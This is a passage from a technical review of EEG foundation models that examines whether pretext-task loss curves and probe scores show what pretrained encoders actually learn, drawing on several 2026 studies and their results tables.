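The same researchers varied training length and encoder size. The table gives the average R² on six labelled datasets. The other rows show how much the pretrained encoder closed the gap in κ between an untrained copy of itself and the small network trained on the labels.

| | 12.7 million weights, standard budget | 12.7 million weights, five times the budget | 69.2 million weights, standard budget |
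|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction R² | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| Gap closed, motor imagery | 14% | 18% | 19% |
| Gap closed, ERPs | −3% | 2% | 2% |
| Gap closed, sleep staging | 101% | 105% | 104% |
| Gap closed, abnormal EEG | 119% | 131% | 140% |

The R² is almost identical in all three columns, so by that test the task is insensitive to settings. The same encoders fail completely on ERPs but beat the supervised network at detecting abnormal EEG. A task that a network learns quickly and to the same level every time can evidently still produce good features. The gains on abnormal EEG also kept rising while the R² barely changed, though the second and third columns each come from a single pretraining run.

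More data also made little difference. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues held the number of training windows fixed and drew them from subsets of a clinical archive ranging from 22 to 23,164 hours. Beyond 222 hours, no family of tasks gained more than 0.012 in κ.

Runs can agree because their loss can't fall any further. In the autoregressive signal, every forecaster's loss would stop falling at the variance of the fresh noise. Reaching this floor does not rule out a shortcut. By definition, an encoder that has taken a shortcut has a loss close to the lowest possible one, and so does an encoder that has learned everything in the signal. Suppose an engineer thinks the two cases equally likely and expects runs to agree in 90% of the shortcut cases and 80% of the others. Seeing them agree raises the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 53%. The figures are invented, but agreement is common in both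 cases, so it can't change the estimate much.

Runs can also agree because they share a limitation. Warner and colleagues trained their second EEG model for four times as many steps as their first, on 75% more data, and on average it reconstructed deleted electrodes only slightly better. On BerlinBCI, one of their four test sets, the older model was better at every level of deletion. They considered several explanations:

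- The new model has to handle many more kinds of gap, so it may have too little capacity for each. But a version with 1.2 billion parameters instead of 380 million did not reconstruct much better in early experiments.
- The encoder passes its information to the decoder through a narrow channel. But widening the channel did not immediately help.
- The way the diffusion decoder adds noise during training may have weakened the signal it learns from.
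- The model may already have extracted everything in the recordings that helps reconstruction. They think this is possible but unlikely.

None of these is a shortcut in itself, and the plateau alone does not separate them.

A high plateau is no easier to interpret. A loss that falls slowly and stays high doesn't show that the task demands deep structure, because the task may be impossible, as Warner and colleagues suspect of their sparsest masks. Their results on the AAD dataset look like an example. With 20%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the electrodes deleted, the model's error was 0.89, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.84 of the signal's energy, so making the task harder changed almost nothing. The model could recover only about a sixth of the energy, and a tenth of the electrodes were enough for that. A component common to the whole scalp, such as the shared reference, would produce this pattern.

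Finally, settings that reach nearly the same loss can produce features of different quality. In *TrajTok*, Xiong, Hsu and Shahabi (2026) pretrained an encoder on taxi journeys in Porto. They converted each journey's GPS points into a sequence of hexagonal map cells, hid some of the cells, and trained the network to predict them along with the taxi's speed and heading. They then tested the features by using the frozen encoder to find, for each of 1,000 journeys, the one with the most similar route among 10,000 others. After 60,000 training steps, hiding 25%, 30% or 35% of the sequence gave validation losses of 0.095, 0.098 and 0.098. The encoder's first choice was correct for 29.6%, 35.1% and 30.8% of the journeys. Chance moves such a score by about 1.5 points either way, so the results for 25% and 35% are indistinguishable, but hiding 30% probably gave better features.

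EEG provides a cleaner example. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained two encoders on the same motor-imagery recordings, one by reconstruction alone and one with a small extra loss for predicting the labels. Their R² between 8 and 30 Hz was nearly the same (0.553 and 0.551), but probes on new people scored a κ of 0.07 for the first and 0.37 for the second.

They also estimated how much the label helps with the pretext task. They measured how much the error of the best linear predictor of a hidden half-window fell when it was given the label, and compared this with the drop from adding an artificial signature to the signal. Knowing the label helped as much as a signature of 0.15 standard deviations on sleep recordings and 0.11 on clinical ones, but only 0.03 on motor imagery and 0.015 on ERPs. If these are average amplitudes, squaring them gives the share of the variance, which is about 2%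 for sleep and 0.1% for motor imagery. Differences this small would be lost in the normal fluctuations of a loss curve, though a nonlinear network might gain more from the label than a linear predictor.

### Comparing the plateau with a fixed rule

A plateau is informative when it matches the score of a rule that learns nothing. The table makes this comparison for BCI2000, another of the test sets used by Warner and colleagues. They deleted a random share of the electrodes and reconstructed them with their model and with spherical-spline interpolation. The last column shows the model's skill, which is the share of the error it removes relative to the better of the spline and predicting zero (an error of 1).

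| Electrodes deleted | Model's error | Spline's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.367 | 0.385 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.419 | 0.457 | 8% |
| 75% | 0.507 | 0.777 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.711 | 1.715 | 29% |

The model's error is lowest in the first row, where it has also learned least beyond the geometry of the head. The gap there, 0.018, is about the size of the uncertainty in either figure. Measured against the spline alone, skill in the last row would be 59%, but half of that comes from the spline doing worse than predicting nothing.

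If the network only matches the baseline, that is good evidence that it has learned nothing more than the rule, or nothing more that lowers the loss. But a network can beat the spline by a third and still have learned only a better model of how current spreads through the head. The comparison is also valid only if the network and the baseline are scored on the same targets. Xiong and colleagues found that a taxi standing still or driving slowly produces runs of identical cells, and that a network can fill a mask inside such a run by copying the cell at either end. After 12,000 steps, validation loss was 0.276 with ordinary masks and 0.297 with masks that avoid such positions, but the route search found the right journey 28.6% of the time with ordinary masks and 30.8% with the others. The lower loss came from easier targets, so choosing between the masks by loss would have meant choosing the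 worse one.

### Probing every checkpoint

The most direct evidence comes from fitting the same type of probe to the encoder at intervals during training. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did this on the motor-imagery recordings at nine checkpoints between 4.1 and 12.3 million windows. The κ of the encoder trained by reconstruction alone stayed between 0.065 and 0.081. They fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, so an outdated classifier can't explain why κ stayed flat.

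Probe scores can also fall while reconstruction improves. Warner and colleagues tested their model at several points in training on eleven classification tasks, some of which are below.

| Task | Chance | Accuracy at 50,000 / 400,000 / 575,000 steps | Reconstruction error at the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a hand movement | 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.50 | 1.09 / 1.05 / 1.02 |
| Response to faces | 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.58 | 1.06 / 1.01 / 1.02 |
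| Shift of visual attention | 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.55 / 0.50 | 1.08 / 1.05 / 1.03 |
| Mental imagery | 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.66 / 0.55 / 0.54 |
| Response to one's own error | 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 1.08 / 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Depression | 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.82 |

Average accuracy over all eleven tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.63 to 0.57. This is weaker evidence against reconstruction than it looks, because most of the decline came after step 400,000, when the researchers also changed the training. They switched off a loss term that pushed the features towards a Gaussian distribution, and 40,000 steps later they dropped four of the eight kinds of mask. Either change could have contributed. For each task, they trained the encoder further on the labels instead of freezing it, so the scores measure how good a starting point it was.

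On seven of the eleven tasks, the final model's reconstruction error had fallen but was still above 1, which is worse than predicting zero. Warner and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as reconstructing extremely well.

Making the model larger did not improve its features. The version with 1.2 billion parameters classified worse than the one with 380 million. Across eight EEG models, including these two, the number of parameters explained less than 1% of the variation in average ranking.

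The taxi encoder declined in a similar way, although its masks did not change. When Xiong and colleagues extended training from 60,000 to 120,000 steps, the validation loss fell from 0.098 to 0.073. But the share of journeys for which the encoder ranked the right match first also fell, from 0.351 to 0.257, and the share with the right match in its top ten fell from 0.781 to 0.624. Training and validation loss both fell, so this is not ordinary overfitting. The encoder may have kept some useful information that the search missed, because the search compares averaged features directly. A fitted probe might still have recovered that information. At 60,000 steps, fitting a small search head raised the share ranked first from 0.351 to 0.435.

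For photographs, Medina Moreira and colleagues found the same divergence in autoencoders that see the whole image. With longer pretraining, the reconstruction error kept falling while linear probes on the features got worse. Results were mixed for their masked networks, which were pretrained on images in 100 classes. When the probe was trained briefly, accuracy rose from 40.0% after 100 pretraining passes through the data to 47.6% after 200 and 51.4% after 641. When the probe was trained for longer, the encoder pretrained for 200 passes scored 61.5% and the one pretrained for 641 scored 59.1%. The batch size and learning rate also differed between the pretraining schedules, so the effect of pretraining time alone is unclear. But the ranking of two checkpoints can depend on how long the probe is trained.

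### A case that can be solved exactly

Any of these experiments could have had some flaw in the training. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) remove that doubt in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* by using artificial data for which they can calculate the best possible networks.

Each example has d values, which are the sum of noise and two hidden factors. The factors are two fixed directions, u and v, which appear in each example with strengths λ and ν. In the main setup, λ is a normally distributed random number, and ν is +√2 if |λ| is greater than 0.674 and −√2 otherwise. The strengths are dependent but uncorrelated, because ν depends on the size of λ and not on its sign. The data are also shrunk along v until the variance there equals that of pure noise. The variance is then 2 along u and 1 in every other direction,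 so v cannot be identified from the covariance matrix.

The autoencoder compresses each example to a single number and uses the same weights w to encode and decode. With w scaled to length 1, its output is w·σ(wᵀx), where σ is a fixed function. If σ leaves its input unchanged, the network is linear and equivalent to PCA. Storing u removes 2 units of squared error, while storing v removes only 1, the same as storing a direction of pure noise, so the linear network learns u. No other σ can achieve a lower loss, because for any direction w the linear network already outputs the projection of x onto w, which is the closest point to x along that direction.

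If the label is the side of v on which an example falls, the linear network has the lowest training and test loss, but its features classify at chance. Networks with common nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU and ELU have higher loss but classify much better. ReLU has a higher test loss than ELU but better accuracy once there is enough data. Choosing among these three networks by validation loss would therefore select the linear one, whose features contain no information about the label.

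The model also qualifies the idea that a simple feature learned first crowds out a better one. Let m_u and m_v be the overlaps of the weights with the two directions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Early in training they grow roughly as

dm_u/dt = a·m_u  and  dm_v/dt = b·m_u²

where a and b depend on σ and on how the strengths are related. Random weights in 10,000 dimensions start with overlaps of about 0.01. With a = b = 1, by the time m_u reaches 0.1, m_v has only reached 0.015. When m_u is 0.3, m_v is 0.055 and growing quickly. The network finds the easy factor first, and the easy factor then helps it find the hidden one. For the tanh function b is zero in this example, and the network never finds v in the range of data they studied.

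This proves that the loss can rank networks in the wrong order, but it does not estimate how often that happens. The network has one hidden unit, Conde Mendes and colleagues designed the second factor so that it does not show up in the covariance, and they compare different networks rather than stages of one training run. They leave masked prediction to future work.

### How to read a pretext training curve

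1. Before training, score the obvious fixed rules and a linear regression on the same hidden values, and draw each score as a horizontal line on the loss plot.
2. Plot the loss on hidden values only, with a separate curve for each kind of mask, forecasting horizon or frequency band. An average can go flat when one part has finished and another never started.
3. Save checkpoints at widening intervals, because most of the change happens early. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues saved theirs after 16, 64, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 updates. Mark on the plot any change to the masks, the loss or the learning rate, since a falling learning rate can flatten a curve by itself.
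4. Fit a fresh probe at every checkpoint, including the untrained encoder, on at least two different downstream tasks. Train a small network on the labels for comparison.
5. Read the two sets of curves together:

| Pretext loss | Probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, at the level of a fixed rule | No better than the untrained encoder, while the network trained on labels does well | A shortcut with respect to this task |
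| Flat, at the level of a fixed rule | Well above the untrained encoder | The task is easy and its features are useful |
| Flat, clearly better than the fixed rules | No better than the untrained encoder | The network has learned more than the rules, but nothing this task can use |
| Flat, no better than predicting zero | Flat | The visible input may not determine the hidden part, so try an easier mask |
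| Still falling | Falling | The pretext and downstream tasks have diverged, so keep an earlier checkpoint |
| Still falling | Rising | Continue training |

If the engineer uses the probe to choose which checkpoint to keep, the final test should be run on different people from those used for that choice.

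## What probes show about the learned features

Probe scores can help interpret a loss curve only if they are reliable. They depend on the probe's design, the people in the test and the choice of baselines.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues probed every encoder in their study in the same way:

1. They cut the recordings into four-second windows and divided the people into three groups, about 45% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 40% for the test. All windows from one person stayed in one group. In the smallest datasets, each person served as the test in turn.
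2. They froze the encoder and ran every window through it. An encoder usually outputs many feature vectors per window, called tokens. REVE, for example, produces about one token for each second of each electrode, so a window from 19 electrodes gives 76 tokens of 512 numbers each.
3. They pooled the tokens into a single vector and fitted a linear classifier on it.
4. They chose the strength of regularisation and the length of training by the score on the second group, then refitted the probe on the first two groups together.
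5. They scored the refitted probe on the third group, repeated the fit from three random starts and averaged the scores.

Their pooling step takes a weighted average of the tokens zᵢ:

z = Σᵢ aᵢ·zᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·zᵢ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(q·zⱼ/√D)

D is the length of a token, and q is a list of D numbers that the probe learns. These numbers start at zero, so every token has the same weight at first, and training shifts weight towards the tokens that help classification. For four classes and D = 512, the probe has 512 + 4 × 513 = 2,564 trainable parameters, compared with about 69 million in the larger version of REVE. A probe this small can learn little by itself, so its score mostly reflects the encoder's features.

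A small example shows how to calculate Cohen's κ. Suppose that a person saw a target picture in 40 of 200 windows, and a probe has to find them:

| | Probe answers "target" | Probe answers "no target" |
|---|---|---|
| Target shown | 20 | 20 |
| No target shown | 20 | 140 |

The probe is right on 160 windows, an accuracy of 0.80. Both the true labels and the answers are "target" 20% of the time, so unrelated answers would agree with the labels at a rate of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Therefore

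κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A probe that always predicted "no target" would also be right 80% of the time, but its chance agreement would be 0.80, giving a κ of 0.

### What each baseline isolates

Chance is the weakest baseline, and a probe can beat it by luck if the test includes few people. A researcher can estimate how likely this is by shuffling the labels and refitting the probe many times. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, did this for a probe that used REVE's features to tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia in 59 people, with 38,912 features per person. The probe's AUC was 0.670 with the real diagnoses (chance is 0.5). It averaged 0.517 over 100 shuffles, but nine of them did at least as well as the real diagnoses.

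The untrained copy of an encoder shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the form of the input, which can be most of it. In steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) tasks, a person looks at one of several lights that flicker at different rates, and the classifier identifies the light from the rhythm it evokes in the EEG. On one SSVEP dataset, the model BIOT scored a κ of 0.866 with random weights, higher than pretrained REVE's 0.816. BIOT receives the strength of each frequency as its input, so the flicker rate is probably easy to read before any training. Pretraining lowered BIOT's score to 0.645.

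For the same reason, a ranking of pretrained models is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining. On a motor-imagery dataset of 62 people, pretrained REVE scored 0.304 and pretrained EEG-DINO scored 0.125. Untrained copies of the two models scored 0.256 and 0.077. Pretraining improved both by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the difference between them existed before pretraining.

Handcrafted features test whether pretraining adds anything to what an EEG researcher can compute directly. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used the power spectrum of each channel, the covariance between channels in six frequency bands, and coherency, which measures how consistently the rhythms in two channels keep the same relative timing. They computed the covariance over the whole window and over each half and quarter. With 19 channels, this gives 15,998 numbers per window, which they reduced with PCA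 to at most the length of the encoder's pooled vector.

None of these baselines can show that the data contain the label, so the researchers also trained EEGNet, a small convolutional network, from scratch on the labelled windows. On one ERP dataset, the average κ was 0.006 for untrained encoders and 0.005 for pretrained ones, and adding handcrafted features left it at 0.001. EEGNet reached 0.341 on the same windows with the same split of participants, so the low scores don't mean that single windows are too noisy to contain the response.

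### Twenty-three encoders on 34 datasets

In their main comparison, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues paired each of 23 published encoder configurations with an untrained copy. The published encoders were trained on pretext tasks including masked reconstruction, contrastive learning and latent prediction, in which a network predicts the features of hidden data instead of its raw values. The 34 datasets covered eight families of tasks. Some encoders could not read some datasets, which left 652 encoder-dataset pairs.

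For each pair the researchers computed two gains:

Δ_pre = s(Z_P) − s(Z_0)

Δ_H = s(H, Z_P) − s(H, Z_0)

Here s is the probe's κ on the test participants, Z_P and Z_0 are the features of the pretrained encoder and its untrained copy, and H is the set of handcrafted features. Δ_pre is the gain from the pretrained weights, and Δ_H is the part of that gain that remains when both probes also receive the handcrafted features. The last column of the table shows how far pretraining moved the score from the untrained encoder towards EEGNet.

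| Task family | κ, untrained | κ, pretrained | Δ_pre | Δ_H | Gap to EEGNet closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.269 | 0.431 | +0.162 | +0.007 | 63% |
| Clinical | 0.258 | 0.363 | +0.105 | +0.002 | 63% |
| SSVEP | 0.120 | 0.175 | +0.055 | +0.002 | 16% |
| Motor imagery | 0.075 | 0.104 | +0.029 | 0.000 | 9% |
| ERP | 0.018 | 0.015 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −1% |
| Average of the five | | | +0.070 | +0.002 | |

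Only the sleep and clinical gains have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The clinical family includes tasks such as detecting seizures and abnormal recordings. The small gains on motor imagery and ERPs do not mean that these tasks are nearly impossible, since EEGNet reached 0.41 on motor imagery and 0.26 on ERPs. One condition for a shortcut is a score close to the untrained baseline. On average, the encoders meet this condition on ERPs and nearly meet it on motor imagery.

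Handcrafted features removed almost all of the advantage. Power spectra alone cut the sleep gain from 0.162 to 0.016 and the clinical gain from 0.105 to 0.016. BrainOmni, the model with the largest gains, improved on its untrained copy by 0.443 on sleep and 0.475 on clinical tasks, but by only 0.001 and 0.003 when both were combined with handcrafted features.

A Δ_H near zero has different causes in different families. On sleep, an untrained encoder with handcrafted features scored 0.564, slightly more than EEGNet's 0.53, so pretraining had little left to add. On motor imagery, the same combination scored 0.220, about half of EEGNet's score. Pretraining had much more room to help there, but the probe could not extract the missing information from the pretrained features.

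Δ_H can detect useful encoder features even alongside thousands of handcrafted ones. When both were combined with handcrafted features, encoders trained partly on the labels beat encoders trained by reconstruction alone by 0.20 on motor imagery and 0.26 on ERPs. Leaving out the PCA step changed little, although the clinical Δ_H rose from 0.002 to 0.013.

Another possible problem is that many of these encoders were trained on signals with different filtering and scaling. The researchers reprocessed the motor-imagery recordings and four of the ERP datasets, restoring frequencies up to 75 Hz and the original differences in amplitude, and repeated the comparison for 20 encoders. The average gain never changed by more than 0.01.

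Some models differed from the averages. REVE kept a gain of 0.066 on ERPs after the researchers added handcrafted features, and LEAD, a model designed for detecting Alzheimer's disease, kept 0.058 on clinical tasks. Pretraining hurt some models, such as Neuro-GPT, which lost 0.166 on motor imagery.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, ran a smaller comparison with similar baselines on five published models and one of their own. None of the six beat a baseline of power in five frequency bands on motor imagery or emotion recognition. On sleep, untrained copies matched or beat half of the models. This agrees with the larger study better than the large average sleep gain in the table suggests. Four of the published models appear in both studies, and three of those (LaBraM, EEGPT and LUNA) gained less than 0.04 on sleep in the larger one, where the average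 gain comes from other models.

### When a probe scores at chance

A linear probe can miss information that the features contain. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they have the same sign. Together they determine the label, but neither predicts it alone, and a linear classifier can label at most three of the four combinations correctly. A small nonlinear classifier would solve the task easily.

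Pooling can destroy information before it reaches the classifier. For example, a feature might measure the strength of a brain rhythm, with one token for each side of the head. When a person imagines moving the left hand, the values might be 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and for the right hand they might be 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases. Learned pooling weights can help only if the tokens also contain information about which side they come from.

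Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured how pooling affected the encoders they had trained directly on motor-imagery recordings. They compared attention pooling, which uses learned weights, with a plain average and an average over time that keeps the electrodes separate. The table gives κ on new people.

| Encoder | Attention | Plain average | Electrodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
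| Reconstruction only | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Keeping the electrodes separate nearly quadruples the score of the reconstruction-only encoder, so the attention probe greatly understated what the encoder's features contain. But the untrained encoder also reaches more than half of that score, and the encoder trained on labels still scores higher. The effect was smaller across the published encoders. On the 85 motor-imagery pairs that all three kinds of pooling could handle, the average gain from pretraining was 0.046 with attention, 0.026 with a plain average and 0.061 with the electrodes kept separate. On ERPs, it was within 0.01 of zero with all three.

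A researcher can also skip pooling and give the classifier all the tokens in one long vector. *NeuroAtlas* (2026) reports that this works substantially better than averaging for decoding tasks of this kind, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that it reveals task information in a model called NeuroRVQ that averaging misses. However, it makes the probe much larger. For REVE's 76 tokens and four classes, the classifier has about 156,000 weights, while each dataset in the 34-dataset study has at most 6,000 windows. Scores from probes of such different sizes are hard to compare, which is why Maye-Lasserre and colleagues chose attention pooling.

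Averaging over time also discards the order of events. *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* tests for this directly with a target that depends on order, a measure of how long fluctuations in the strength of the alpha rhythm persist. A small convolutional network predicted this target from the features before pooling, once in their true order and once shuffled. For CBraMod, R² was 0.074 higher with the true order. For BIOT, the difference was −0.004 with one batch size and +0.036 with another. Pooling may therefore have hidden information about the alpha rhythm in CBraMod's features, though drifts in the recording also depend on order and could explain the gain.

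Probe results also depend on which layer the features come from. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, tested five models on one motor-imagery task and two ERP tasks, starting with a plain average of the last layer's tokens. Choosing a better way to summarise that layer raised the score in all 15 model-task combinations, and taking features from a different layer raised it further in 12. These changes also reordered the models, with CBraMod's average rank among the five improving from 4.00 to 2.67.

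Fu and colleagues made these choices on separate development data, which is essential because choosing a layer by its test score inflates that score. If twelve layers were equally good and each test score had an independent random error of 0.02, the best score would be about 0.03 too high on average. When Jeon and colleagues chose the layer by test score, they found scores were inflated by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

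The researchers' own model shows how probing every layer can reveal a fault. On motor imagery, the output of its last layer scored an AUC of 0.507, while power in five frequency bands scored 0.741. An early stage of the same encoder reached 0.708, so the later stages had lost the information. An untrained copy had the same early peak, so pretraining had not created it. The researchers also found that the code for the model's input filters divided by the sampling rate twice. Filters meant for 2 to 100 Hz therefore passed almost nothing above 1 Hz, and the share of power in the motor-imagery range, 8 to 30 Hz, fell from 14% at the input to 0.58% after filtering. This error removed much of the relevant signal before the pretext task could use it, and a chance-level probe score on this model could be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut.

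### What fine-tuning recovers

Features that a frozen probe cannot use might still be a good starting point for training on labels. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this with REVE on one dataset from each of the five families. They trained the whole encoder on the labels, starting from either pretrained or random weights. They also tried LoRA, which keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains small added matrices, about 2% of the encoder's size. The table gives the advantage of pretrained over random weights, followed by the κ of the pretrained encoder after training.

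| Task | Advantage, frozen | Advantage, full fine-tuning | Advantage, LoRA | κ, full fine-tuning | κ, LoRA | κ, EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.379 | 0.384 | 0.395 |
| ERP | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.341 |
| SSVEP | 0.232 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.896 | 0.886 | 0.894 |
| Sleep staging | 0.231 | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.552 | 0.556 | 0.537 |
| Clinical | 0.284 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.532 |
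| Average | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.524 | 0.540 | 0.540 |

Pretraining gives about the same average advantage with a frozen encoder as with a fine-tuned one, and the researchers conclude that freezing hides little of its benefit. But fine-tuning more than doubled the advantage on motor imagery, and LoRA raised it from 0.079 to 0.215 on ERPs. REVE's pretrained weights were evidently more useful on these two tasks than they appeared with the frozen probe. The fine-tuned model still did not beat EEGNet, which needs no pretraining, on either task.

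The results for pretraining are worse when labels are scarce, which is when it is meant to help. With 32 labelled windows per class, its advantage on motor imagery and ERPs was at most 0.013, whether the researchers froze the encoder or fine-tuned it. On sleep and clinical tasks, the advantage remained between 0.26 and 0.40. Pretraining also made fine-tuning faster on sleep, clinical and SSVEP tasks, where the model reached 90% of its best validation score within 1 to 2.3 passes through the data, compared with 5 to 9 when starting from random weights.

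This control covers only the model with the largest ERP gain in the 23-encoder comparison, so other models may do worse. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned six models on five datasets and found that pretraining clearly helped in only 5 of the 30 combinations. They counted a gain as clear if it was more than twice its standard deviation across five runs. They also warn that using the same learning rate for pretrained and random weights favours the pretrained model, because random weights usually need a higher rate. According to Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* similarly found that, with little data, fine-tuned models often failed to beat compact networks or older methods by a significant margin.

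### When the features identify the person

A high probe score can also mislead. Lin and colleagues describe a chronic stress dataset of 70 recordings from 17 people, 14 of whom had the same label in every recording. An earlier evaluation, with recordings from the same people in both the training and test data, reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90, the best of four random splits. A probe can reach such a score by identifying each person and using the label from their training recordings. When Lin and colleagues tested only on new people, three pretrained models and five classical methods scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than chance.

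The features of EEG encoders differ a lot between people. Lin and colleagues measured the share of variance in the features that comes from these differences, for three models on four datasets. In all 12 combinations, the share was 13 to 89 times what they found in random numbers, and fine-tuning on the labels increased it by 10 to 63 percentage points. Kommineni and colleagues found that probes identified the person better than the task in brain–computer interface recordings.

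Differences between people can also make the label harder to decode. Lin and colleagues removed the feature directions that a linear classifier could use to tell people apart. On datasets where each person had recordings with both labels, such as rest and mental arithmetic, this raised label decoding by 6 to 12 percentage points. The method would not work for a diagnosis that never changes within a person, because the directions that separate people include any that separate patients from healthy volunteers.

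Testing on new people prevents a probe from recalling labels, but the probe can still use a personal trait that correlates with the label. If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy volunteers, a probe can score well by detecting age. A comparison with an untrained encoder does not rule this out either, because pretraining may make personal traits easier to detect. *Self-supervised EEG pretraining amplifies individual differences in neural representations* reports this effect for NeuroGPT, using recordings from 18 people. The pretrained model's features differed more between individuals than raw EEG or the features of untrained models. They also better predicted fMRI signals recorded at the same time, so individual differences are not always a nuisance.

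A classifier does not necessarily use everything that a probe can read from the features. In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) fitted motor-imagery classifiers on frozen features, then scrambled the electrode positions that the encoders received. The features moved by 81% of their original length in LaBraM and 71% in REVE, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points for LaBraM and 11.5 for REVE. LaBraM's accuracy had less room to fall, since it started at 35% on a four-class task where chance is 25%. To show that a classifier relies on identity, a researcher has to remove the identity information and see whether the score changes.

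### When the features identify the dataset

Zare tested whether features also reveal which dataset a recording comes from, using 88 people from a Greek dementia study and 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital. Probes on five pretrained models all separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. They still did so with 88 recordings from each set, but scored about 0.5 with shuffled dataset labels. For REVE, the AUC stayed above 0.999 even after Zare limited both sets to the same frequency range and rescaled every window. The sets differ in equipment, population and mix of diagnoses, so the test cannot show which difference the probes used. If a researcher took the patients from one set and the healthy volunteers from the other, a probe could appear to diagnose dementia perfectly by recognising the dataset, much as the X-ray classifier relied on the hospital.

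Diagnosis within the Korean set was much harder. Zare had the probes distinguish healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia. The five models had AUCs between 0.527 and 0.677, while simple handcrafted features reached 0.734. In a separate comparison, REVE scored 0.570 with its pretrained weights and 0.667 with random ones. The random weights scored higher in all three repetitions, but the repetitions reused the same recordings, so they are not independent evidence. The dataset has no general patient identifiers, so some patients may appear in both training and test data. On 172 test recordings without such overlap, handcrafted features still scored higher than REVE (0.717 versus 0.565).

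On seizure detection, by contrast, pretrained REVE scored 0.793 and untrained copies averaged 0.691. Each task therefore needs its own untrained baseline. REVE also beat the strongest handcrafted baseline on seizures by 5.4 percentage points, but the advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 11.2.

BIOT scored highest on the seizure data, at 0.875, but its pretraining had included that dataset. Its features may suit those recordings better than recordings from a new hospital. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues checked whether such overlap could explain their own results. Across their datasets, pretraining helped sleep and clinical tasks by 0.120 more than motor imagery and ERPs. The difference was 0.113 when they left out encoder-dataset pairs with known overlap.

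## Testing whether simple statistics are enough

Probes show that most pretrained encoders add little on motor imagery and ERPs, but not why. The encoder may be too small, the clinical recordings may not suit these tasks, or the pretext task may not need the information that the labels depend on. To tell these explanations apart, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues changed the training. They first reduced the pretraining signals to a few statistics and checked whether pretraining got worse. In a second experiment, they added the labels to the training loss and later removed them.

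### Scrambling a recording without changing its spectrum

Any four-second window of EEG is a sum of waves at different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, which sets its height, and a phase, which sets when its peaks occur. The main transformation keeps every amplitude and shifts every phase by a random angle, drawn separately for each frequency but shared by all channels. If the complex number X_c(k) holds the amplitude and phase of wave k in channel c, the new value is

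Y_c(k) = X_c(k)·e^(iφ_k)

The power spectrum depends only on the amplitudes, so it stays the same. The cross-spectrum, which describes how two channels relate at each frequency, also stays the same. For channels c and d it is X_c(k) times the complex conjugate of X_d(k), so the two rotations cancel. For example, if the 10 Hz wave has a phase of 40° at one electrode and 60° at another, a shift of 130° changes the phases to 170° and 190°, which are still 20° apart. The variance of each channel and the covariances between channels are unchanged too.

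The transformation destroys waveforms and timing. A sharp spike consists of waves at many frequencies whose peaks coincide at one moment. Shifting each wave by a different random amount misaligns the peaks and spreads the spike's energy over the window. Physicists use the same method, called surrogate-data testing, to test whether a time series contains structure beyond its spectrum.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared this transformation with three others that keep less.

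| Signal | How they made it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rotation | The same random phase shifts in every channel | Each channel's spectrum and the cross-spectra |
| Separate rotations | Different random phase shifts in each channel | Each channel's spectrum |
| Covariance noise | Fresh random noise at every moment, mixed across channels | Roughly, which channels rise and fall together |
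| Plain noise | Independent random noise in each channel | Roughly, each channel's mean and variance |

They used each kind of signal in two ways. First, they pretrained a small version of REVE from scratch by masked reconstruction, hiding 75% of the patches and taking both the visible input and the hidden target from the transformed window. They then measured reconstruction and fitted probes on real EEG. Second, they trained EEGNet on the labels, using transformed signals for both training and testing. If pretraining still works after a transformation but EEGNet fails, the transformation has removed information that is necessary for decoding but not for the pretext task.

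### What pretraining needs and what decoding needs

The table gives averages over six labelled datasets. The first two score columns are for the pretrained encoder on real EEG, and the last is for EEGNet on the transformed signals.

| Signal | Reconstruction R² | κ, probe on pretrained encoder | κ, EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real EEG | 0.657 | 0.347 | 0.523 |
| Shared rotation | 0.648 | 0.349 | 0.373 |
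| Separate rotations | 0.053 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
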